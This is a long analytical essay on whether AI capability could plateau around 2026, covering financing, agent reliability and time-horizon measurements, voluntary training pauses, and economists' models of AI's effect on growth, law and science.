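Money looked like the tightest of these limits in late 2026. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, reports that companies had issued over $500 billion of AI-related debt that year. The technology giants that run large data centres accounted for $279 billion, more than two and a half times what they issued in all of 2025. In three months, the extra interest that lenders demanded for risk rose by 5.57 percentage points for CoreWeave, which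 rents out AI computing, and by 1.78 points for Oracle. OpenAI's cash outflow was on course to reach $45 billion for the year, about 80% more than earlier forecasts, although its expected revenue had also risen, to $35 billion.

OpenAI has argued that its spending on compute pays for itself. Its compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year, and it presented this as a cycle in which more compute leads to better models, more customers and more money for compute. Ord thinks the causation mostly runs the other way, with revenue determining how much compute OpenAI can afford. If compute drove revenue, tripling compute would have to triple revenue every year, even as OpenAI changed how it trains its models and finds customers, and he finds that implausible. He seems right that the matching growth rates don't establish that compute drives revenue. But a better model can be worth far more than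 its score suggests if it is the first that can do a job someone will pay for.

### Errors that add up

If one wrong step ruins a task, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time, because 0.99^100 is about 0.37. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, used this argument in 2023 against models that write one token after another. He claimed that their chance of answering correctly shrinks exponentially with the length of the answer.

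The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. But an agent that tests its own code can notice a mistake and fix it. The best evidence on how often agents do so comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers gave agents 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, and timed skilled people on the same tasks. They defined an agent's 50% time horizon as the time people need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model they tested in early 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes, but its horizon at an 80% success rate was only 15 minutes.

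In May 2025, Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, showed that a very simple model fitted these results fairly well. It gave each agent a constant chance of failing in every minute of human work, like a radioactive atom's constant chance of decaying:

chance of success = 0.5^(t / T)

Here t is the length of the task and T is the agent's 50% horizon. An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete a two-hour task 25% of the time. For a 99% chance of success, the task would have to be about one-seventieth as long as the horizon.

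Ord later changed his mind. In Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who found that every model became less likely to fail as a task went on. Hamilton's curve can be written with one more parameter, k:

chance of success = 0.5^((t / T)^k)

When k is 1, this model is the same as Ord's first. Hamilton found that k was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. At 0.6, an agent has about a 6% chance of completing a task ten times longer than its horizon, compared with 0.1% under the first model. So the argument from independent errors was too pessimistic about very long tasks.

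It was also too optimistic about short tasks. With k at 0.6, a task must be roughly 1,200 times shorter than the 50% horizon for the agent to succeed 99% of the time. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. Depending on the curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours could be 99% reliable on ten-minute tasks or only on half-minute ones. Ord calls these 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and much useful work requires that reliability.

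Compounding errors cause a plateau only if the error rate stops falling. In METR's early data, the 50% and 80% horizons both doubled about every seven months, which suggests that failure rates were halving at the same pace. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, called the problem a "march of nines", in which going from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. He expected useful agents to take about a decade, which would be slow progress but not a fizzle. Compounding errors explain why reliability lags behind capability better than they explain a permanent limit.

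### A halt by governments or investors

Aaronson and Barak use nuclear power as their model for a technology that politics can stop. In 2026, AI companies began to slow development themselves. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after incidents involving its agents. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would not begin pretraining its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

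Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic delayed the model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But if time horizons double every seven months, six weeks is about a fifth of the doubling time. Anthropic's decision to move over 100 more employees to safety work, including senior technical leaders, could slow its progress for longer.

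In October, Anthropic told investors in a prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. A sceptical blogger objects in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic can check this, and that the company kept releasing products. The blogger still believes that something was postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. OpenAI also kept releasing models, and in early December Mowshowitz's *AI #197* described GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model.

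The pauses have so far been short, but the companies have also proposed stronger measures. Amodei wants legislation that would limit AI doing AI research and control the pace of development. Pachocki has suggested that developers agree on a level of loss that none of them will cross until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. This would be a deliberate plateau, lasting until the safety research was done or a company or country outside the agreement went past the limit. The Vanguard USA found no mention of any other developer having agreed to Pachocki's proposal.

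Investors could stop progress more abruptly than governments could. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, but only 27% of that went to serving paid use, according to Világgazdaság. Most of the rest went to training, research and free users. If lenders stopped funding a company like this, it could cut its research and keep selling its existing models. Customers could then go on using those models but would not get new ones.

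### The measured trend to late 2026

The time horizons that METR measures grew quickly after early 2025. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, at four hours. That is 16 times the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from about a year earlier, or four doublings, although METR revised its tasks in between.

The measure then reached its ceiling. METR's collection contains few tasks that take people more than a day, and an agent that solves nearly all of them fails too rarely for METR to measure its limit. METR regards estimates above about 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. If its chart went flat now, that would therefore reflect the limits of the test more than the limits of AI.

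Some forecasters instead estimate horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. Naam notes that the index has risen steadily for years. In METR's sample, the 80% horizon doubled with each gain of about five points. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, applied this relationship to Anthropic's internal version of the index and estimated that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

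Naam thinks such estimates badly overstate what AI can do in real work. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for tasks their own researchers give to AI. From these, he calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, which are 33 and 41 times shorter than the benchmarks imply. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on the METR trend.

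Part of this gap comes from how people measure the tasks. METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster at the same work. Naam also had to adjust OpenAI's figure for vague requests and broken tools, so the exact ratio is uncertain. His evidence still gives serious reason to doubt that benchmark horizons forecast useful work, but it shows slower growth from a lower level, not a plateau.

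OpenAI's loss figures suggest that AI progress is accelerating. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads them as nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then falling rapidly from GPT-5.3 onwards. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI credits the steep improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute. But OpenAI chose the test data, and only OpenAI can check the results. It also acknowledges that the measure misses gains from longer thinking and that nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, so the figures don't show how much further loss can fall.

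Several predictions of a plateau have failed. Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. The unreliability he complained of persists, but AI kept improving. Late in 2024, many people in the industry concluded that building larger models had stopped working. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading champion of scaling, said the field was back in "the age of wonder and discovery". If OpenAI's figures are right, people in the industry were correct that progress from pretraining had slowed. But reinforcement learning and longer thinking kept improving models' abilities, and progress from pretraining later recovered.

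Narayanan and Kapoor gave their June 2024 essay *AI scaling myths* the subtitle "Scaling will run out. The question is when." Six months later, in *Is AI progress slowing down?* (2024), they and Ströbl called it premature to declare model scaling dead. That caution has held up well. Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis that AI is a normal technology does not depend on scaling running out.

Ord's forecast of a slowdown from 2027 is still untested, but it has some support. A long-running Stanford study of AI found in November that scaling was hitting limits and that AI "is not yet paying its way", according to the news article *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026). The second finding may prove more important, because developers can sometimes replace a technique that stops working, but they cannot keep training larger models without funding.

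### What forecasters say

Few forecasters expect Aaronson and Barak's version of a fizzle. In *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), members of the forecasting site Metaculus divide 100% among the five worlds as of 2050. In early July 2025, 230 forecasters gave AI-Fizzle 11.8%, the lowest of the five, and Futurama 27.1%, the highest. Futurama had risen to 29.9% by late August. In mid-December 2025, AI-Fizzle was at 10% and Futurama at 36% in *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, a play-money market on Manifold.

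The chance of AI capability levelling off for several years could be well above 12%, because forecasters had to choose among five extreme worlds rather than estimate the probability of a plateau. A plateau that began in 2028 and ended in 2040 could still lead to any of the other worlds by 2050. AI might also level off after causing a revolution, which would be closer to Futurama. All three sets of figures predate the advances and pauses of 2026.

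### A fizzle that began now

If no developer ever trained a better model than those of December 2026, companies would still have systems that can resolve open mathematics problems. On Naam's figures, though, those systems complete only about 15 minutes of real research work with 80% reliability. Engineers would keep making them cheaper and building better software around them. Most employers would have plenty left to do, since few had redesigned their work around AI. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites an estimate that generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of US working hours in August 2025.

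When Aaronson and Barak described AI-Fizzle in April 2023, the best public model was GPT-4. They thought AI in that world would have a limited impact "for both good and bad", and that regulation would not matter much. Neither assumption would be safe if the fizzle began today. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and Amodei said this was typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. Attackers can also look for such flaws with existing models.

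If AI stopped improving now, the financial damage would also be worse than in 2023, when most investors had only just begun to spend. Companies borrowed over $500 billion for AI in 2026, much of it on the expectation that better models would bring in more revenue. If those models never came, some borrowers could fail while their customers were still learning to use the existing ones.

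## How much growth an ordinary AI would bring

Even among economists who treat AI as one more labour-saving tool, estimates of how much it will add to growth differ more than tenfold. One prominent estimate for the decade ahead is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, and another is 1.5 points. The gain depends on how much work AI can take over or speed up, how much money this saves, and how much the remaining work limits overall growth.

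### Acemoglu's calculation

The low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared that year's Nobel prize, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which turns savings on individual tasks into a gain for the whole economy:

TFP gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

If AI cut the cost of 10% of all work by 10%, the economy could produce about 1% more with the same labour and capital.

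To estimate the share of tasks, Acemoglu starts with other researchers' ratings of which tasks AI could do or help with. Weighting each occupation by its total wages, he finds that these make up 20% of US labour tasks. But automating a task can cost more than it saves. A study of computer vision (software that interprets images) found that AI could profitably do only 23% of the tasks it was suited to. Acemoglu applies that figure to all AI, which leaves 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6% of tasks.

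For the saving, he averages two experiments in which workers used generative AI, and gets 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up only a little over half of the cost of the work in question, so the overall saving is 14.4%. The whole calculation is then:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

This is a gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.064% a year. The April 2024 draft gave 0.71%, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted in its post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024).

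Acemoglu thinks even a 0.66% TFP gain is probably too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. He assumes that at most 73% of the affected tasks are like this and that AI saves only a quarter as much on the rest. This lowers the average saving by about a fifth and the TFP gain to 0.53%.

GDP would rise by more than TFP because firms would also invest in new equipment. Using his original estimate of a 0.66% TFP gain, Acemoglu expects GDP to rise by 0.93% to 1.16% over the decade, or by up to 1.56% if firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier automation. He points out that people would consume less to fund the extra investment, so they would be better off by less than the rise in GDP.

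### Which input drives the result

Doubling any of the three inputs doubles the answer, so what matters is which of them could be furthest from the truth.

| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| AI is suited to 40% of tasks, not 20% | 1.3% |
| AI saves 54% of labour costs, not 27% | 1.3% |
| Half of the suitable tasks are worth automating, not 23% | 1.4% |
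| All of the suitable tasks are worth automating | 2.9% |
| 40% suitable, half of them worth automating, 54% saved | 5.8% |

The 23% profitable share looks like the weakest estimate. A factory that wants a camera to spot faulty parts may have to pay for a system built for that job, and the cost is hard to recover if only a few people do the work. A language model is already trained, and an employer can use the same one for letters, summaries and code, so the profitable share is probably much higher for language models than for computer vision. But Acemoglu also assumes that every profitable task will be automated within ten years, which is fast if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly organisations change.

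None of the three changes in the table produces a boom by itself, but together they raise the yearly gain from 0.06% to almost 0.6%. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Aghion and Bunel (2024) challenged some of Acemoglu's data choices and got a similar figure, 0.7 percentage points a year. When Acemoglu himself included larger savings from an experiment with programmers, or assumed cheaper chips, the ten-year total rose only to about 0.9%.

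Acemoglu's method is more convincing than his estimate. It requires anyone who predicts a large gain to say which tasks will become cheaper and by how much. But it leaves out improvements to work that machines already do, as well as any change AI might make to science, which he thinks is unlikely to matter much within ten years. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that AI may do the most for human well-being through medical research, even if GDP hardly changes.

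The calculation also leaves out new kinds of work, which could raise productivity considerably. Acemoglu warns that some of this work would be harmful, such as making deepfakes and manipulative advertising. In a speculative example based on a study of social media, AI appears to raise GDP by 2% while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72% of their consumption.

### Weak links

Hulten's theorem works well for small changes, but if AI made a third of all work almost free, the result would depend much more on the other two thirds. Economists call a task a weak link if it is hard to replace and stays slow or costly, because such a task limits total output however cheap the others become. Michael Kremer's 1993 version of this idea is called the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

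If AI makes a share s of tasks A times more productive, the simplest weak-link model multiplies output by

1 / ((1 − s) + s / A)

Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work and AI does 30 hours of that work ten times faster. That part now takes 3 hours, so the product takes 73. The same workers can make 37% more (100/73 ≈ 1.37). If AI did that part instantly, the product would still take 70 hours and the gain would be 43%, only six points higher.

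With Acemoglu's inputs, the formula gives 0.67%, nearly the same as his answer. The weak-link model is therefore consistent with his calculation and extends it to changes too large for Hulten's theorem to apply.

| Share of tasks, s | Output multiplies by, if A = 10 | Output multiplies by, if A is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
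| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

As the automated share of work (s) approaches 1, output is limited only by how good AI is at the tasks (A). Most of the gain comes from the last few tasks. Automating the first 30% of work perfectly raises output by less than half, while going from 90% to 99% raises it tenfold. This is why Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not accelerate much until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

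These are one-off gains in the level of output, and how much they add to yearly growth depends on how long they take. A 37% gain adds about 3.2% a year if it is spread over ten years, and about 0.8% a year if it is spread over forty. If AI then fizzled, so that s and A stopped rising, growth would return to its old rate once firms finished adopting the existing systems.

Jones also warns that weak links can cause AI's harms to arrive before its benefits. Growth requires nearly all the links to improve, but an attacker can do great damage by breaking one, for instance by hacking the financial system. Slow growth would therefore be poor evidence that AI was safe.

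### How easily tasks replace one another

The 100-hour example assumes that a product needs its tasks in fixed proportions. A builder who gets architectural drawings instantly and for free still needs an electrician for every house. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and it is zero when the proportions are fixed. The example also assumes that workers can move freely to the tasks AI cannot do.

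Jones and Tonetti, who teach at Stanford, keep the output of the other tasks unchanged instead. For an unlimited improvement in a share s of the economy, their result is

output multiplies by (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

When σ is 1/2, the exponent is 1 and the formula reduces to 1/(1 − s), the same as in the simple model. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so free and unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2%.

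Their larger example is cognitive work. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour, and they suppose that AI takes over half of that, or a third of GDP, with unlimited productivity. GDP would then rise by about 14% if σ is 0.25, 19% if it is 0.3, 50% if it is 0.5 and 238% if it is 0.75. If σ were 1, output would be infinite. These results differ only because of σ, since AI's productivity is unlimited in every case.

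Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. The best evidence that σ is well below 1 comes from computers. A desktop machine has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, according to Jones (quoted in Conversable Economist), but its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. This is a strong argument that cheap computation cannot replace everything else, but it does little to show whether σ is 0.3 or 0.5. The gain is 19% if σ is 0.3 and 50% if it is 0.5.

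The right value may also depend on how long people have to adjust. In the year after AI makes legal drafting free, a law firm still has the same number of court appearances to staff. Over twenty years, clients and courts might settle far more disputes in writing, so court appearances would limit the firm's output less. Estimates based on firms' short-term reactions could therefore understate AI's eventual effect.

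### Gains that hide in the accounts

Productivity figures may be misleading in the early years of a new technology. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology also have to develop new processes, products and skills. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson point out in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that national accounts measure much of this investment poorly.

An insurer might have 100 employees who settle 100,000 claims a year. It moves five of them off claims to redesign the work around AI, and the company settles only 95,000. Measured productivity has fallen by 5%, even though the five are building something of value. Later all 100 return to claims and settle 110,000 a year. Measured productivity jumps by 16%, which appears in the statistics as pure efficiency, although part of it is the return on the earlier redesign. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J.

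Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied this reasoning to American investment in computer hardware and software. After they counted the hidden investments, TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. That gap had built up over many years, so the correction to growth in any one year was much smaller.

The J-curve is a good reason not to conclude from a few years of weak productivity growth that AI has failed. However, a tool that never raised productivity would also produce an early dip, as firms spent time on projects that produced nothing useful. To tell the two cases apart, economists would have to measure the reorganisation itself or wait to see whether an upswing follows. The J-curve affects when the gain appears in the statistics, not how large it eventually is.

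### What electricity and computers added

If AI is a normal technology, the obvious comparison is with electricity and computers. Neither raised the long-run growth rate of the American economy. Average income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet.

These inventions may still have contributed a lot. The blog Conversable Economist, written by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, suggests that the economy may have needed all of them just to keep growing at 2%. The gains from each invention eventually run out, so growth might have slowed without new ones. AI could likewise contribute a lot without visibly changing the trend.

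The productivity boom that computers brought in the late 1990s ended early, as Krugman noted. In a 2022 presentation, *The Productivity J-Curve*, Syverson reported that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. In Australia, output per hour grew by 2.2% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.2% from 2005 to 2021. If computers accounted for the whole difference, they raised Australian productivity by about 10% over the earlier period. They probably accounted for only part of it, but even half that gain would be several times Acemoglu's estimate for AI.

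Factories finished switching to electric power only in the 1940s, some sixty years after the first central power stations, according to Rinehart's (2026) testimony to the US Senate's banking committee. A technology that spreads this slowly can transform an economy and still add only a fraction of a percentage point to growth in most years. One that raised output by half over sixty years, for example, would add an average of 0.7 percentage points a year.

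### What forecasters expect

Acemoglu cites two much larger forecasts from 2023. Goldman Sachs predicted that AI would raise annual American productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points for a decade. The McKinsey Global Institute expected AI and other automation together to add 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points to annual GDP growth in advanced economies.

The most informative recent forecast is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute with co-authors from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. The survey, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, covered 69 leading economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 people with outstanding forecasting records and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and GDP growth of 2.5% a year. Government agencies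 and private forecasters typically predicted 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

The respondents also chose among scenarios for 2030, including a slow one in which AI is a capable assistant to people (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) and a rapid one in which it surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Even in the rapid scenario, they expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025 (Marginal Revolution, *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*, 2026).

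| Forecast | Method | Period | Yearly effect or growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Share of tasks × cost saving | Ten years | +0.064 points of TFP growth |
| Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's approach with different data | Ten years | +0.7 points of TFP growth |
| Goldman Sachs | The bank's own forecast | Ten years | +1.5 points of US productivity growth |
| McKinsey | Estimate for AI and other automation together | About ten years | +1.5 to 3.4 points of GDP growth |
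| Forecasting Research Institute, all groups | Survey median | Next 5 and 25 years | GDP growth of 2.5%, against baselines of 2.0% and 1.7% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid AI progress | Survey, assuming the scenario comes true | By 2050 | GDP growth of 3.5% |

These figures measure different things, which exaggerates some of the gaps between them. When TFP rises, firms usually add capital too. If capital keeps pace with output and earns a third of income, labour productivity grows 1.5 times as fast as TFP. Aghion and Bunel's 0.7 points would then become about 1.05, not far below Goldman Sachs's 1.5. Acemoglu's estimate would still be only about 0.1.

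The survey's 2.5% forecast covers all growth, and AI's share of it is uncertain. If the government and private baseline forecasts include no effect from AI, respondents expected AI to add between 0.5 and 0.8 percentage points a year. But those forecasts may already include some effect, and respondents may have been more optimistic for other reasons. The survey also closed before most of the AI advances of 2026.

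The most useful finding in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* may be that the experts' growth forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what powerful AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. Better forecasts of AI capability would therefore settle only a small part of the argument about growth.

### Why some models predict explosive growth

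Some economists and AI researchers think that growth could reach 30% a year or more. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu's review of the arguments, is one work that raises this possibility. The models behind this view drop the assumption that some essential work will always need people.

Today, a firm that keeps adding machines gets less and less out of each one, because it runs short of people to operate them and to do everything the machines cannot. If machines could do every task, including building more machines, this shortage would disappear. Output would be proportional to capital, and the growth rate would be

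growth rate = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Jones and Tonetti assume that society invests 20% of output and that 5% of capital wears out each year. Capital is initially worth 2.5 years of output, so each unit of capital yields 0.4 units of output a year. Growth would then be 0.20 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If better machines doubled output per unit of capital, growth would be 11%, and another doubling would raise it to 27%. Since AI would also do the research that improves the machines, nothing in the model stops growth from rising further.

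The result is very different if people still have to do even a small share of essential work. If AI did 95% of tasks with unlimited productivity but could never do the other 5%, then with σ at 0.3, output would rise 3.6-fold. After that, it would grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Spread over fifty years, the 3.6-fold rise would still add about 2.6 percentage points to annual growth, more than doubling the historical rate.

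Jones and Tonetti also simulated how growth might change over time. In one version, machines throughout the economy improve at the pace of the private business sector since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at today's growth rate. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth reaches almost 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

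Neither simulation deserves much confidence as a forecast. An earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti had income 19% higher by 2060 in the slow case, and they call the numbers preliminary. They asked ChatGPT how much work firms had automated in each period, a step they call heroic. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The fast case also starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate.

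The disagreement about weak links is more fundamental than these measurement problems. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the dispute to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows and weak links will constrain growth less, and so expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

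Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may need people for decades include comforting a patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. Better robots might do the rewiring. People may always want human athletes, but a shortage of athletes seems unlikely to hold back the production of steel or medicine. The model treats every task as essential, so it probably underestimates growth in an economy that can go without some things and redesign others. Explosive growth would still require land and natural resources, which AI cannot create, and even robots that build robots need metal and energy.

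The split of income between capital and labor could eventually show which side is right. If machines take over every task, all income ends up going to the owners of capital. If some essential work always needs people, the products of machines become so cheap that nearly all spending goes to that work, and capital's share falls towards zero. But when machines improve at their historical pace, Jones and Tonetti's growth paths for full and incomplete automation look the same for the next 75 years. The paths separate by the middle of the century only in the version where machines improve much faster.

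## Work, professions and public institutions if AI stays ordinary

If AI remains a normal technology, it will do more of the work that people can specify precisely, while people decide what needs doing, check the results and take responsibility for them. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect the public to benefit automatically. Courts, universities, hospitals and government agencies can all absorb productivity gains before they reach anyone else, and most reforms that would prevent this have opponents.

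### What people would still do

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan sorts tasks by whether anyone can verify the result. He expects AI to take over more and more of the verifiable work, such as making software run faster. But a company can't verify in the same way whether the software was worth building. He compares the change to the move from rowboats to ships. Rowers both propelled and steered the boat. Once engines propelled the ships, steering and navigation grew into dozens of specialised jobs.

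Narayanan expects many of the new jobs to consist of evaluation. Whenever AI improves, someone has to check whether it is good enough for a law office or a newsroom. In science, he predicts roles for people who turn solutions found by AI into explanations other scientists can understand. He considers evaluation very resistant to automation, but this is not obvious, since his own team's reliability study used an AI model to judge safety.

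Accountability may be a stronger reason to keep human workers. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk for Persuasion, Narayanan said that AI already writes most code but that a person still has to answer for what a company delivers. Mounk objected that this may reflect how companies work today, where managers want someone to blame if things go wrong. He suggested that a company built around AI from the start might need far fewer people. Narayanan called this a key disagreement with critics who accept his timescale but expect a larger transformation.

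Mounk's objection is strongest where mistakes do little harm. An online shop can let AI handle complaints and refund the customers it treats badly, but a hospital cannot handle prescriptions this way while the law requires a licensed person to take responsibility. Narayanan wants people to stay in control, and said in his keynote that a future in which AI owns companies and fires people would be dystopian even if the AI had good goals.

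Human responsibility can also become a formality. If an insurance manager has to approve 400 AI decisions in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each, and she may be legally responsible for decisions she can't check properly. Meaningful supervision would require more staff, but competition would push employers to hire fewer.

The division of labour also depends on what developers choose to build. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that too much AI research aims to replace workers and too little to help people and AI models work together. They blame economic incentives and the culture of computer science.

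### Law: cheaper documents, expensive disputes

Some partners at large American law firms charge over $2,300 an hour, and millions of people cannot afford a lawyer. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) argues that clients pay for outcomes, such as a settled dispute, and that these will not necessarily become cheaper even when AI drafts legal documents almost for free.

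A simple model shows how competition between the two sides of a lawsuit can cancel a productivity gain. Suppose two companies are fighting over an amount V, each unit of legal work costs c, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the work done. Each side then keeps adding work until one more unit costs as much as it adds to its expected winnings, which happens at

work per side = V / (4c)

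Each side therefore spends c × V / (4c), or V/4, whatever the value of c. In a $1 million dispute where work costs $1,000 a unit, each side buys 250 units and spends $250,000. If AI cuts the price to $100, each side buys 2,500 units, still spends $250,000 and still has an even chance of winning. Judges do not decide cases by volume, so the model overstates the effect, but it explains why a lower cost per document need not lower the total bill.

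Curl and colleagues find a precedent in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. Digital search made documents easier to review, but computers also created far more documents that each side could demand. Among large American companies, average litigation costs in big cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. A trade association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties produced over 1,000 pages for every page they showed at trial. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is too limited to show that digitisation caused the increase.

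This argument does not apply to wills, which have no opposing side. It is also weak for people who have no legal help. More than 70% of Americans sued by debt collectors lose because they never respond, even though many of the claims have no merit. Basic advice could change the outcome for them, and licensing rules are the bigger obstacle.

American states forbid people without a licence to apply the law to someone's particular circumstances. New York lets debt defendants respond by ticking boxes on a form, but one of the boxes is for "laches", a defence based on unreasonable delay. Upsolve, a non-profit, trained volunteers to explain the form and asked a federal court to protect them from prosecution. It won in 2022, but an appeals court overturned the decision in 2025 because the lower court had applied the wrong free-speech test. It is unclear whether a chatbot could legally give the same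 advice.

If AI made it easy to sue, the courts might not cope. Curl and colleagues cite an estimate by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel that litigation will grow two- to fivefold. He also calculated that moving all $2.7 billion of American civil legal aid funding to the federal courts would raise their capacity by at most 30%. Some state courts are so overwhelmed by debt cases that they already leave those cases to assistants.

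Judges could prevent much of the escalation by limiting how much each side may file or demand. In the model above, a limit of 250 units would let AI cut each side's spending from $250,000 to $25,000. Judges can also appoint neutral experts and officials to manage discovery. Lawyers who bill by the hour would have reason to object. Hiring more judges would relieve the courts, but Congress would have to pay for them and agree on who appoints them.

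Licensing reform has already met resistance. Arizona dropped its restrictions on who may own a law firm, and Utah let companies apply for exemptions from its ownership and licensing rules. Lawyers and commerce groups petitioned both states' supreme courts to limit the experiments, although Utah's regulator had received only twenty complaints. Arizona's court refused, and the number of authorised providers grew from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah's court tightened its requirements, and the number there fell from 39 to 11. Whether AI reaches people who need legal help may therefore depend as much on a state's judges as on the quality of the AI.

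### Science: more papers without more progress

In July 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?*, described a "production-progress paradox". The rate at which scientists publish papers grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, yet the available measures suggest that progress stayed constant or slowed. They cite several kinds of evidence:

- "Disruptive" papers, which later researchers cite without citing the work they were based on, make up a shrinking share of the total. Their number has stayed roughly constant.
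- Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s. The scientists rated the earlier ones about as highly as the later ones.
- In 1970, scientists had published 90% of the discoveries that won Nobel prizes within the previous 20 years. By 2015, the share was 50%.
- In semiconductors, agriculture and medicine, economists found that each researcher contributed less and less to measurable improvement.

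Each measure has flaws. Citation habits have changed, and the disruption measure misses AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The Nobel committees may have a longer queue of deserving discoveries. Together, the findings are good evidence that science gets less progress from each paper and researcher. They are weaker evidence that total progress has slowed, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this.

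They suspect that part of the cause is that too many papers are published. Scientists can read only so many, so they concentrate on the famous ones, and unusual ideas go unnoticed. Universities add to the problem by rewarding researchers for publishing often. AI could make this worse by making papers easier to write. It could also spread mistakes. Older machine-learning methods had already led to errors in over 600 papers across 30 fields.

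Accurate predictions can delay scientific progress if they make a wrong theory look good enough. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth kept their predictions accurate by adding small extra circles to the orbits. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI will similarly help scientists make accurate predictions while keeping wrong theories.

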